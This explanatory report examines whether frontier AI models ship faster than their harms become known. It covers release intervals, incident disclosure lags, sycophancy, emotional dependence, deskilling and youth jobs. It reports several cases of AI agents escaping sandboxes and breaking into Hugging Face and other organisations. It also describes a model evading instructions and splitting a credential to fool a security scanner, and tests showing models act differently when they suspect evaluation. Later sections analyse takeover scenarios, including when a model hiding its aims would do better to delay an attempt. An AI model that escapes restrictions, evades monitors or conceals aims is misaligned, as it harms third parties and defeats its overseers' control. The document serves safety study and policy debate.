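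The policy still commits the company to delay in two situations, both of which concern models capable enough to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
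- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Neither commitment covers a close race against a less careful rival, where the pressure to shorten the wait is greatest. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause in other situations, but does not promise one.

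A conditional promise makes sense in an assurance game, where each firm wants to hold back if the other does. But the policy requires a lot of evidence about competitors before the promise applies, and Anthropic expects often to lack it. In the two-firm example, a firm that counts all the harm should hold back unless it thinks its rival is more than 75 per cent likely to go ahead. If the chance of harm were 10 per cent instead of 20, the threshold would be 18 per cent. Whether Anthropic's standard is reasonable therefore depends heavily on how dangerous it thinks the next model is.

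Anthropic's decision to continue also affects what its rivals expect. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that by racing towards superintelligence to set a good example, Anthropic induces others to race as well. In an assurance game, this could make the belief that others will not stop self-fulfilling. Anthropic's defenders can reply that a developer that falls behind has less influence on how others behave. Anthropic credits its original policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within months.

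Besides competition, Anthropic (2026) cited slow progress by governments and safeguards that no company could achieve alone as reasons for its new policy. Another reason was that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such long studies finish.

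In this case, Anthropic had moved ahead before it had enough evidence to judge the risk. It responded by applying the stricter safeguards while the question remained open. Those safeguards can reduce the harm from a model, but they don't show how dangerous the next one will be.

Some developers still delay steps despite competition. In November 2026, Anthropic said it had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using new frontier models to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days.

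## Are AI models released faster than their harms come to light?

OpenAI and Anthropic each release a new leading model every six to eight weeks. Users notice obvious faults within days, and the developer can correct them before the next release. But in 2026, several break-ins by AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) took about three months or more to become public. Slower harms, such as doctors losing skills, have taken researchers years to detect.

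### How far apart are the releases?

The table lists the two companies' leading models since November 2025. It leaves out smaller and cheaper ones, such as GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes as an efficient model for everyday work. Most of the dates up to June 2026 come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, and those for November 2026 come from TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

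| OpenAI | Weeks since last | Anthropic | Weeks since last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1, 13 November 2025 | | Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | |
| GPT-5.2, 11 December | 4 | Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | 10 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, 5 February 2026 | 8 | Claude Opus 4.7, 16 April | 10 |
| GPT-5.4, 5 March | 4 | Claude Opus 4.8, 28 May | 6 |
| GPT-5.5, 23 April | 7 | Claude Fable 5, 9 June | 2 |
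| GPT-5.6, early July | about 11 | Claude Opus 5, 24 July | 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | about 8 | Claude Fable 5.1, 1 September | 6 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November | 11 | Claude Opus 5.5, 22 September | 3 |
| | | Claude Fable 5.2, 9 November | 7 |
| **Median** | **8** | **Median** | **6** |

Two of the dates are approximate. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* places GPT-5.6 a little under two months before GPT-6 Astra. For Claude Opus 5, the table uses the date of test results from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning benchmark. Without Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's median would be seven weeks.

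OpenAI's last interval between releases would have been shorter if the company had not scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports. If both companies' releases are combined in one sequence, the median gap is about two and a half weeks.

Other measures show a similar pattern. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 had the highest score from its release in March 2023 until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Between then and June 2026, the lead changed 17 times, and the median time in the lead was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The lead on another index, run by the company Artificial Analysis, changed again in November, when Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude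 Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*).

Anyone worried about AI's effects on society has to consider all developers' releases together. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counts 44 major models, including some smaller ones, from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between January and 18 November 2026. That is about one a week, with 12 in the last six weeks. In early September, all four companies released models within three days. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman told CNBC that everyone was releasing faster, partly because people were back from their summer holidays (IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026)).

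Releasing models in smaller steps doesn't help if the steps come proportionally more often, as with rising drug doses. Most of these steps may be small (Claude Opus 4.7 scored less than one point above Opus 4.6 on Epoch's index), but Anthropic's best score still rose from 149.6 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 161.0 for Claude Fable 5 in 28 weeks, or about 0.4 points a week. At that rate, if a harm takes 12 weeks to come to light, the best score will have risen by about 5 points, which is the difference between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. Each score is uncertain by several points, but the rise from Opus 4.5 to Fable 5 is larger than that uncertainty.

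Some developers briefly limit a new model to a small group of users before releasing it more widely. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October 2026 and at first gave it only to selected cybersecurity defenders, according to FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース8選* (2026). TecAdmin dates the wider release to 10 November, 13 days later. That may be enough time for those users to find an obvious fault, but not one that takes three months to discover.

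Users also change models quickly, which makes slow harm harder to trace. TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models* reports data from Vercel, whose service connects software developers to AI models. A typical model's use on that service peaks within four weeks of its launch, and Vercel estimates a half-life of about six weeks. Vercel's customers probably switch more readily than most people. But someone who changed models every seven weeks would have used about four by the time a harm that took six months to develop appeared, and it would be hard to tell which one had caused it.

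Harm can also happen before release, while developers train a model, test it and, often, use it internally. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The model that did most of the hacking was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so no list of releases would include it. The interval between risky steps is therefore shorter than the table suggests.

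### A fault that users could see

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, even when they described bad ideas. According to OpenAI's post the following month, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company had concluded by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day, so the update was reversed less than a week after its release began.

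In this case, wide use revealed the problem quickly, because a very large number of people received the update at about the same time and could see the flattery in the answers. OpenAI's tests before the release had missed it. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, and although some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, the company had no test for flattery and released it.

OpenAI could also reverse the update quickly because ChatGPT runs on computers it controls. The French company Mistral could not do this with Mistral Large 4 because it published the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, on 29 October 2026, according to FORSMILE. Mistral can stop offering the weights, but it can't delete copies people have already downloaded.

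Some people may have suffered lasting harm despite the quick correction. Flattery might strengthen a person's delusion or encourage them to stop taking medicine, and the consequences could appear weeks after the model was changed back.

### How OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's technical report on the attack, published in August 2026, gives enough dates to separate the lags.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
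| --- | --- |
| 26 May | Agents get around their restrictions and reach the internet. An internal team notices some disallowed access at about this time |
| 27 June | A monitoring alert leads staff to a cybersecurity test. They decide not to stop it |
| 5 July | After a second alert, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal system, and take it offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
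| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face reports the attack publicly |
| 19 July | A third alert prompts OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were involved |

Hugging Face noticed the attack within days, and OpenAI traced it nine days after it began. But that was 55 days after the agents first reached the internet, which is about one release interval. During those 55 days, OpenAI released GPT-5.6, whose largest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, was the other model involved in the attack. The public version had safeguards that OpenAI had switched off for the tests. In later experiments, restoring ChatGPT's normal software and instructions reduced a model's tendency to attack the computer systems around it, and the largest reduction was more than 100-fold.

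Each company had only part of the evidence. Hugging Face knew that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but not whose agent it was (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*) or which model was behind the attack (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)). OpenAI had records of what its agents had done, but did not know that they had attacked anyone. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face login credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack.

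OpenAI's slow response caused part of the delay. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts in hindsight that it could have responded sooner to some early signals. Stopping the tests on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, might have prevented it. But the agents later escaped by a different route, so fixing only the fault they had used in June would not have been enough.

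After tracing the attack, OpenAI had 45 days to use what it had learned before its next major release, GPT-6 Astra. By the time of the release, it had built a test of whether a model goes beyond its permitted targets when a task is difficult or impossible. Tested without the safeguards used in public products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. This is a good example of one step informing the next, but OpenAI designed and ran the test itself, and the result is strong evidence only about situations similar to those tested.

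### Break-ins that took months to become public

Three other cases took longer to come to light. SBS News reported in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had gained access on 18 June to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not receive a report until 10 September. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had breached three organisations during cybersecurity tests, in incidents going back to April. According to The Indian Express, Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May, and Google confirmed this in September.

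| Case | When it happened | When others learned the cause | Time between |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 21 July | 10 days from the start |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 18 June | 10 September | 12 weeks |
| Anthropic, earliest breach | April | 30 July | 13 to 17 weeks |
| Google, three companies | May | September | 13 to 22 weeks |

The intervals in the table may include time when the company already knew what had happened and was still investigating, so it may have learned from an incident before the interval ended. Rivals, regulators and possible victims usually have to wait until the company discloses it.

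The public learned of these incidents in a very different order from how they happened. The attack on Hugging Face was the last of the four to begin but the first to become public. After the attack, OpenAI searched millions of records of past training and testing for similar behaviour. This suggests some of the earlier incidents came to light only because companies had begun to look for them.

By early July 2026, agents from all three companies had broken into outside systems, but the companies had not yet found or disclosed the break-ins. OpenAI and Anthropic had also released several more models by then, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. The lack of disclosed incidents was very weak evidence of safety.

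### Emotional dependence

Harms to users' mental health may not have a single event that can be dated. For the 2025 paper *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or unrestricted conversations. People who used the chatbot more each day ended the study lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people.

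The researchers did not assign how much people used the chatbot, so the heavy users may have been lonelier for other reasons. The study also had no comparison group without a chatbot. It is therefore better evidence about the differences between text and voice than about whether chatbots make people lonely. Voice seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text at first, but this advantage shrank among heavy users.

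A four-week study like this one fits between model releases, so a developer could repeat it before each launch. But it could not detect dependence that takes a year to develop. The paper also appeared more than two years after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022.

Claims about self-harm have reached the courts slowly too. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They said that he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and that it contributed to his death. OpenAI denies responsibility. By the time they sued, GPT-5 had already replaced GPT-4o, the model named in the lawsuit, as ChatGPT's default.

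A lawsuit cannot show how often a chatbot causes such harm. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 1.2 million of some 800 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Many of them would have had such thoughts anyway, and some may have received useful help from the chatbot. To find out whether a model helps or harms such people, researchers would need to compare similar users and non-users over time.

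Some users' emotional attachment to GPT-4o became visible only when OpenAI withdrew the model, after it had been available for 15 months. When GPT-5 replaced it in August 2025, many users complained that they had lost a companion, and OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers.

### Loss of skill

Doctors use AI during colonoscopies to point out polyps, which are growths in the bowel. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, published in August 2025, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that began using such a system at the end of 2021. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures before and 22.4 per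 cent of 648 after.

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But the study was not a randomised trial. The total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, and busier doctors may miss more. The patients examined without AI in the second period may also have differed from those examined in the first. The system was a specialised image detector, so the result does not transfer directly to language models.

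If the effect was real, it appeared within three months but took more than three and a half years to be published. Most of the feedback time was therefore recognition lag. The centres recorded what the doctors found in each procedure, but it took time for somebody to compare the figures and publish them.

An experiment by Anthropic researchers gives better evidence of causation, but over a much shorter period. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, published in early 2026, Shen and Tamkin asked 52 software developers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar programming library, and randomly assigned them to work with or without an AI assistant. In a quiz soon afterwards, those who had used AI scored 50 per cent on average and the others 67 per cent. The AI users were not significantly faster at the tasks. Because the assignment was random, AI use probably caused the difference in scores. But the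 quiz only measured what people had learned in one session, so it doesn't show whether years of such help would make them worse programmers.

### Jobs for young workers

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, published in August 2025, the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from ADP, a large American payroll company, to compare workers of different ages in occupations more and less exposed to AI. Since late 2022, employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development, had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed workers. In an August 2026 update, they put the gap at 19 per cent. They did not find widespread job losses.

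The comparison accounts for shocks that affect a whole company, so general business conditions are a less convincing explanation. But technology companies had hired unusually many people during the pandemic, and interest rates rose sharply in 2022. Firms that wanted to cut back might have stopped hiring junior programmers even without AI. The decline also began very soon after ChatGPT's launch, when few firms could have changed how they worked.

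Humlum and Vestergaard found more reassuring results for Denmark in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). They linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of hours and pay. Two years after chatbots began to spread, they found no significant effect on either and ruled out average effects larger than 1 per cent. This does not directly contradict the American finding, since an average across existing workers can hide a fall in the hiring of young ones. Denmark may also differ from the United States.

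Like the heart attacks among people who took rofecoxib, unemployment has many causes, so economists can detect an effect of AI only by comparing large groups. The American study appeared 33 months after ChatGPT's launch, and economists still disagree about how much of the change AI caused.

### Which harms come to light before the next release?

The last column divides each lag by one developer's typical release interval of seven weeks.

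| Harm | Time until others knew of it | Releases in that time, at one every seven weeks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o's flattery | Under a week | None |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 10 days | None |
| The same case, from the agents' first escape in May | 8 weeks | 1 |
| Other break-ins | 12 to 22 weeks | 1 to 3 |
| Dependence on chatbots | Over 2 years to the first large trial | About 17 |
| Fewer jobs for young workers | 33 months to the first large study | About 20 |
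| Doctors' loss of skill | Over 3½ years to publication | About 27 |

The last three rows are only illustrations. They measure the time until researchers published good evidence, but the harms may have been visible earlier or may have other causes. Developers also released models less often in 2023 and 2024 than they do now.

The reason for the delay matters more than the exact count. In the polyp study, the fall in performance took three months at most to appear, so faster analysis would have revealed it years earlier. Waiting three months between releases would not have helped a developer if nobody was comparing the figures. For employment, even careful monthly monitoring might take a year or more to distinguish the effect of AI from an ordinary slump.

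A long lag is also less serious when people can reverse the harm. Firms can start hiring graduates again, and doctors may be able to recover a skill with practice. However, graduates who missed their first job may earn less for years.

### Cases that nobody has found yet

As with the withdrawn drugs, we know the lag only for cases that were discovered. Hugging Face had security staff and detailed records, but a smaller organisation might not have noticed an attack.

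Databases of AI incidents share this limitation. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* cites two counts from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. A separate count by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reached 435 in a single month at the start of 2026. Such totals depend heavily on what the compilers include and how they search, as the large difference between these two shows.

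The AI Incident Database's total rose by 55 per cent in a year, but this does not show that AI became more dangerous to use. If use grew by more than 55 per cent, the number of reported incidents per use fell. Slow harms may hardly appear in these totals. When a doctor who is out of practice misses a polyp, for example, neither the doctor nor the patient is likely to know there is anything to report.

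Recent incidents make the average lag look especially short. Suppose break-ins happen at a steady rate and take a year on average to come to light, with exponentially distributed delays. Only about 21 per cent of the break-ins from the past six months would have come to light by now, and the average lag among those would be less than two months.

The record since October 2026 is therefore too recent to support many conclusions about the newest models. If an agent had broken into an outside system on 17 November, the day OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, and reporting had taken as long as in the Medicare case, the victim would have learned of it on 9 February 2027.

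## Can release in stages warn of catastrophic harm from AI?

The break-ins of 2026 did limited damage, so developers could study them and change later models. A catastrophe, such as an AI system taking control from people or a pandemic that someone engineered with AI's help, might leave nobody to learn from it. Release in stages protects people from such an event only if a smaller step first gives a sign of the danger, and somebody recognises it before the next step and acts on it.

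Staged release is most likely to give useful warning of misuse and of faults that AI systems do not hide. It is least likely to warn of a system that behaves well until it is capable enough to succeed at something harmful, and waiting longer between releases does not reveal that danger.

### The case for learning from release

OpenAI used to expect artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at all kinds of mental work, to arrive as one sudden event. It at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model, for this reason, according to *How we think about safety and alignment*. OpenAI now expects a long series of increasingly useful systems, and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. On this view, releasing systems shows how they fail and how people misuse them while the stakes are still fairly low. Release also gives society time to adjust, as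 OpenAI had already argued in *Our approach to AI safety*.

OpenAI accepts that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and that it may have to restrict some models to trusted users. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, still thought the company was too willing to release models. He read its statement as favouring release unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ex-policy lead Brundage accuses the company of rewriting its AI safety history* (2025). Evidence of a slow or hidden harm could rarely meet that standard in time.

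OpenAI's best example is in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes a model that can work by itself for very long periods. OpenAI first gave the model to a limited group inside the company. In one test, the model had instructions to post its results only on Slack, an internal messaging service, but the rules of the public benchmark it was working on required submission to a public website. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its restricted environment and then submitted the results to the website. Earlier models had given up. In another case, the model split a login credential into two pieces so that a security scanner would not recognise it.

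OpenAI suspended access and built new tests from these failures. It trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that reviews a whole series of actions and can pause the work. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour and missed only cases that it judged minor. OpenAI then restored limited access.

Here a small step revealed a fault, and OpenAI repaired it before taking a larger step. But OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the same day it found evidence linking its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. The account was mainly about everyday use by staff, and those agents had been taking cybersecurity tests. Repairing the safeguards for everyday use had not protected the company during the tests.

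In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect people to have much more time for correction than release dates suggest. They argue that a new capability has large effects only after companies have built products with it and organisations have changed how they work. Electricity took nearly forty years to bring clear gains in productivity, because factory owners had to redesign their factories first. Progress is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Self-driving cars have taken more than two decades because developers could safely expand road testing only a little at a time.

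They also argue that nobody would let an AI system make important decisions until it had proved reliable in less important ones. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it steals them. Its owner would shut it down long before anyone put such a system in charge of a factory.

This argument works well for harms that depend on wide adoption, but less well for harms that happen during development, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as a smaller source of risk. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, so slow adoption gave no protection. In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that someone who wants to misuse AI does not have to wait for organisations to adopt it.

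### The case that there is only one try

The researcher John Wentworth calls the usual way of developing technology "iterative design", in which people try something, see what goes wrong and fix it. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (Wentworth, 2022) argues that if this works for AI, people will probably survive, so those who want to reduce the risk of extinction should concentrate on the cases where it does not work. The argument does not show how likely those cases are.

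Some failures stay hidden because of the way people correct the visible ones. Wentworth imagines a manager who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages. The programmers stop the software from reporting errors, and customers have as much trouble as before. He thinks developers do something similar when they train a model on people's ratings of its answers, because this also rewards the model for faults the raters overlook. Suppose a model has 100 faults and raters notice 90 of them. If training removes 45 of those and only disguises the other 45, the model has improved, but it still has 55 faults and the raters see none.

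GPT-4o's flattery is a mild example of a fault that got past users in a small trial, since those in OpenAI's trial seemed to like it. But wider use exposed the fault within days, so a fault that one group misses may still be noticed by others.

Other failures stay hidden because nobody thinks to look for them. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI system to design a cheap fusion generator and finds that it works perfectly, but never asks whether the design could be turned into a bomb. Testing the generator further would not prompt them to ask. Wentworth also points to leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly but did harm that became clear only after decades of large-scale use.

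Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is more concerned about failures that people can't recover from. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he says people could solve alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the aims they intend, if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. But he expects them to get only one chance, the "first critical try," with a system capable of killing everyone.

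In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky argues that developers can safely experiment only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and must then apply the results to systems that are strong enough to do so. This is his answer to the many people who say developers can learn from weaker systems first. He accepts that earlier systems teach developers something, but compares relying on them to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether you can trust them with a billion.

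His example from engineering is Mars Observer, a space probe that NASA launched in 1992. NASA had experience from earlier probes and understood the physics very well, but it lost contact with Mars Observer three days before the probe was due to enter orbit around Mars. Most likely, fuel vapours leaked slowly into the pipes during the eleven-month flight and then exploded. Ground tests had not reproduced those conditions.

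The means of correcting mistakes can also fail. In 1982, engineers sent new battery software to Viking 1, a lander that had been working on Mars for six years. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the engineers could never send a correction.

Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety at OpenAI, disagrees in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, his 2025 response to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He expects AI to become more capable gradually and to cause many increasingly large accidents long before it could destroy humanity. If people still failed, he thinks it would be because they "had many shots and missed them all". He also points out that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the nuclear reactors and spacecraft that failed, but not the ones that worked.

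Both sides accept that AI may eventually be able to cause a catastrophe and that people can learn useful lessons from weaker systems. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay replied that the real disagreement must be about how many of these lessons will still apply to stronger systems. Developers can measure this in part by checking whether safeguards built for one model still work on the next. A long run of successes would be encouraging, but none of them would come from a model that could take over.

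### Sudden takeover

Gradual progress in ability can produce a sudden increase in danger. This could happen, for example, if an AI system must complete ten steps to take control, such as copying itself to outside computers and avoiding detection, and one failure ruins the attempt.

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all ten |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
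| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

If a takeover requires ten steps, a system whose chance of success at each step rises from 80 to 95 per cent becomes more than five times as likely to succeed overall. People who judged the danger only by successful takeovers would have almost no warning. But if the chance at each step were 50 per cent, about 999 attempts in 1,000 would fail, and people would probably notice some of them. Whether a takeover comes without warning therefore depends largely on whether weaker systems make attempts that fail.

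Barak's expectation of many failures is also reassuring because people would not need to respond well to every one. Suppose a failure must leave a visible sign, people must recognise the sign in time, and they must then respond adequately. If each step has an 80 per cent chance of happening once the previous one has happened, a single failure would lead to an adequate response only about half the time. With five failures whose outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one adequate response would be about 97 per cent.

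But the outcomes may not be independent. A company that ignores one warning because it is in a hurry will probably ignore the next for the same reason, so five warnings may be little more useful than one. OpenAI had two alerts before the attack on Hugging Face and continued its tests after both. A critic commenting on Barak's post complains that failures are already growing and that developers only patch each one without dealing with the underlying problem.

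Release in stages also depends on having time to learn between steps. In Yudkowsky and Soares's book, a fictional AI becomes dangerous during a single 16-hour run on 200,000 processors, which would leave no smaller step to learn from. Barak does not believe that a safety method could work one day and fail completely after such a run. He also says that if superintelligence requires an entirely new method instead of larger versions of today's models, it is probably further away than people think. That would leave more time but make the lessons from today's models less relevant.

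### Slow loss of control

People might also lose control of AI gradually. Wentworth quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who worries about AI systems that pursue whatever is easy to measure. One that helps the police might reduce reported crime without making anyone safer, and one that advises investors might make them feel in control of companies they no longer influence. People could correct such problems at first, but as the systems became more complicated, fewer people would understand what was going wrong, and there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that they had lost control.

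Signs of harm could appear early and often without people recognising them. Narayanan and Kapoor explain why by comparing self-driving cars with social media. When a self-driving car hits someone, people can tell which company built it. Cruise, for example, lost its licence and fell behind Waymo, a more careful rival. But researchers still disagree about how much harm social media algorithms do, because many other things affect people's mental health and politics.

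Slow adoption helps less here than Narayanan and Kapoor's general argument suggests. It gives people more years to notice a problem, but it also spreads the effect of AI over those years and mixes it with everything else that changes. To detect the effect, somebody has to be comparing the right groups, as with employment among young workers. People may also be reluctant to act once they depend on the systems, as the American government found with vinyl chloride. Narayanan and Kapoor think gradual harms of this kind are extremely serious but unlikely to end in extinction.

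### Misuse

Staged release has a better chance of warning about misuse, because attackers differ in skill and patience. The less competent ones are likely to try too early, fail and leave evidence, whatever the more capable ones do. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can then close accounts and change its safeguards.

The developer may still find misuse hard to recognise. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of an attacker who uses AI to write emails that trick employees into revealing their passwords. The model receives only a request for a persuasive email, which could just as well be for an advertisement. They therefore want the main defences to be outside the model, in places such as email filters and secure browsers.

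These defences improved by trial and error. Around the turn of the century, teenagers could bring down leading shopping websites and search engines. Worms, programs that copy themselves between computers, did billions of dollars of damage. Companies and software developers gradually made such attacks harder by finding and fixing weaknesses. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to upset the balance between attackers and defenders again, and warn that hospitals, schools and power grids are poorly defended.

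Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that models anyone can download are at most a few months behind the best models that companies keep on their own computers. If so, misuse of a leading model gives defenders only a few months' warning before the same ability appears in a downloadable model, which nobody can withdraw. They conclude that governments should use that time to strengthen defences, but acknowledge that the American government has been slow to do so.

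Trial and error would be much more dangerous with biological weapons, since the first success could kill a very large number of people. An attacker would still need to obtain materials, use specialised equipment and master practical skills that are hard to learn from a text. A company that screens orders for synthetic DNA, for instance, might notice a failed attempt at one of these steps. Such a warning comes from watching laboratories and suppliers, and may not depend on the model's developer.

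### When a system conceals its aims

A system that deliberately hides its aims is a harder case than any of these. Suppose a system has aims that its developers would remove if they knew of them, and is capable enough to realize this. It could then behave well in tests and in ordinary use until it was too powerful for anyone to stop.

Waiting does not reveal a system that hides harmful aims until it is capable enough to succeed, because the timing of the harm depends on the system's capability rather than on how long people wait. In the earlier formula for a quiet period, *F*(*t*) is the share of harms that would have appeared by time *t*. That share stays at zero while the system is too weak to succeed, so a 20 per cent chance that the system is hiding harmful aims is still 20 per cent after ten years of good behaviour.

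One of the replies to Barak distinguishes two levels of capability. Above level X, systems can reliably hide their aims. Above a much higher level, Y, they could take over. Developers can study only systems below X, which may differ from those above it because they are bad at hiding. Suppose that Y is 20 points above X on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, and the best models improve by 0.4 points a week. The period between X and Y, in which systems show no warning signs, would last 50 weeks. At half that speed it would last 100 weeks, with no more signs. The extra time would still be useful if researchers spent it finding ways to detect hidden aims by examining a model's internals.

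The approach to X would also be hard to interpret, because developers would see less misbehaviour in each new model, just as they would if their safety training were working.

Barak finds this scenario very unlikely because a model that waited would have to hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks, and care about what later models achieve. He expects any tendency to act covertly to change gradually from one model to the next, so that developers see it well before the models are superintelligent.

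A model that cares about its successors may have more reason to delay a takeover attempt. Suppose an attempt now would have a 10 per cent chance of success, and a later one 90 per cent. Let *s* be the probability that the model's aims still have any influence by then. Waiting gives a 0.9*s* chance of success, so it is better only if *s* is above about 11 per cent. If a model cared only about what it could do itself and its developer would replace it within months, it might try early and fail, which would warn everyone. A model whose successors shared its aims would do better to wait. This calculation assumes that the model plans consistently towards one goal, and nobody has shown that current models do.

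Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem. They argue that developers can examine the inside of a model, and that better AI can make deception easier but can also help developers detect it. If they are right, the solution is a better test. Their argument gives no reason to expect ordinary use to reveal a system that hides its aims.

### Can developers trust good behaviour?

Some evidence suggests that good behaviour in tests is becoming harder to interpret. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They measured "evaluation awareness", or how often a model's written reasoning shows that it suspects a test. During one experimental training run, the rate rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. They also found evidence that models were less likely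 to act covertly when they believed they were being tested.

How much this matters depends on which tests a model recognises. Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of being a harmful type that misbehaves, on average, in one of every 100 tests it does not recognise and never in tests it recognises. The model then completes 300 tests without misbehaving.

| Tests the model recognises | Chance that it is harmful after 300 clean tests |
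| --- | --- |
| 2%, at random | 1.3% |
| 20.6%, at random | 2.2% |
| Every test in which it would otherwise misbehave | 20% |

If the model recognises tests at random, the increase to 20.6 per cent makes little difference and a few more tests would make up for it, but if it recognises exactly the tests that would have exposed it, passing them is no evidence of safety. Awareness could also be higher than measured, because a model may recognise a test without writing this down.

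Developers also read a model's reasoning to find out why it acted as it did. In the case of the divided credential, the model wrote openly that it was trying to get past the scanner, which made the problem easy to recognise. But in its September 2026 safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported reduced monitorability, meaning that misbehaviour is harder to detect by monitoring the model. The same behaviour might therefore take longer to recognise in a newer model.

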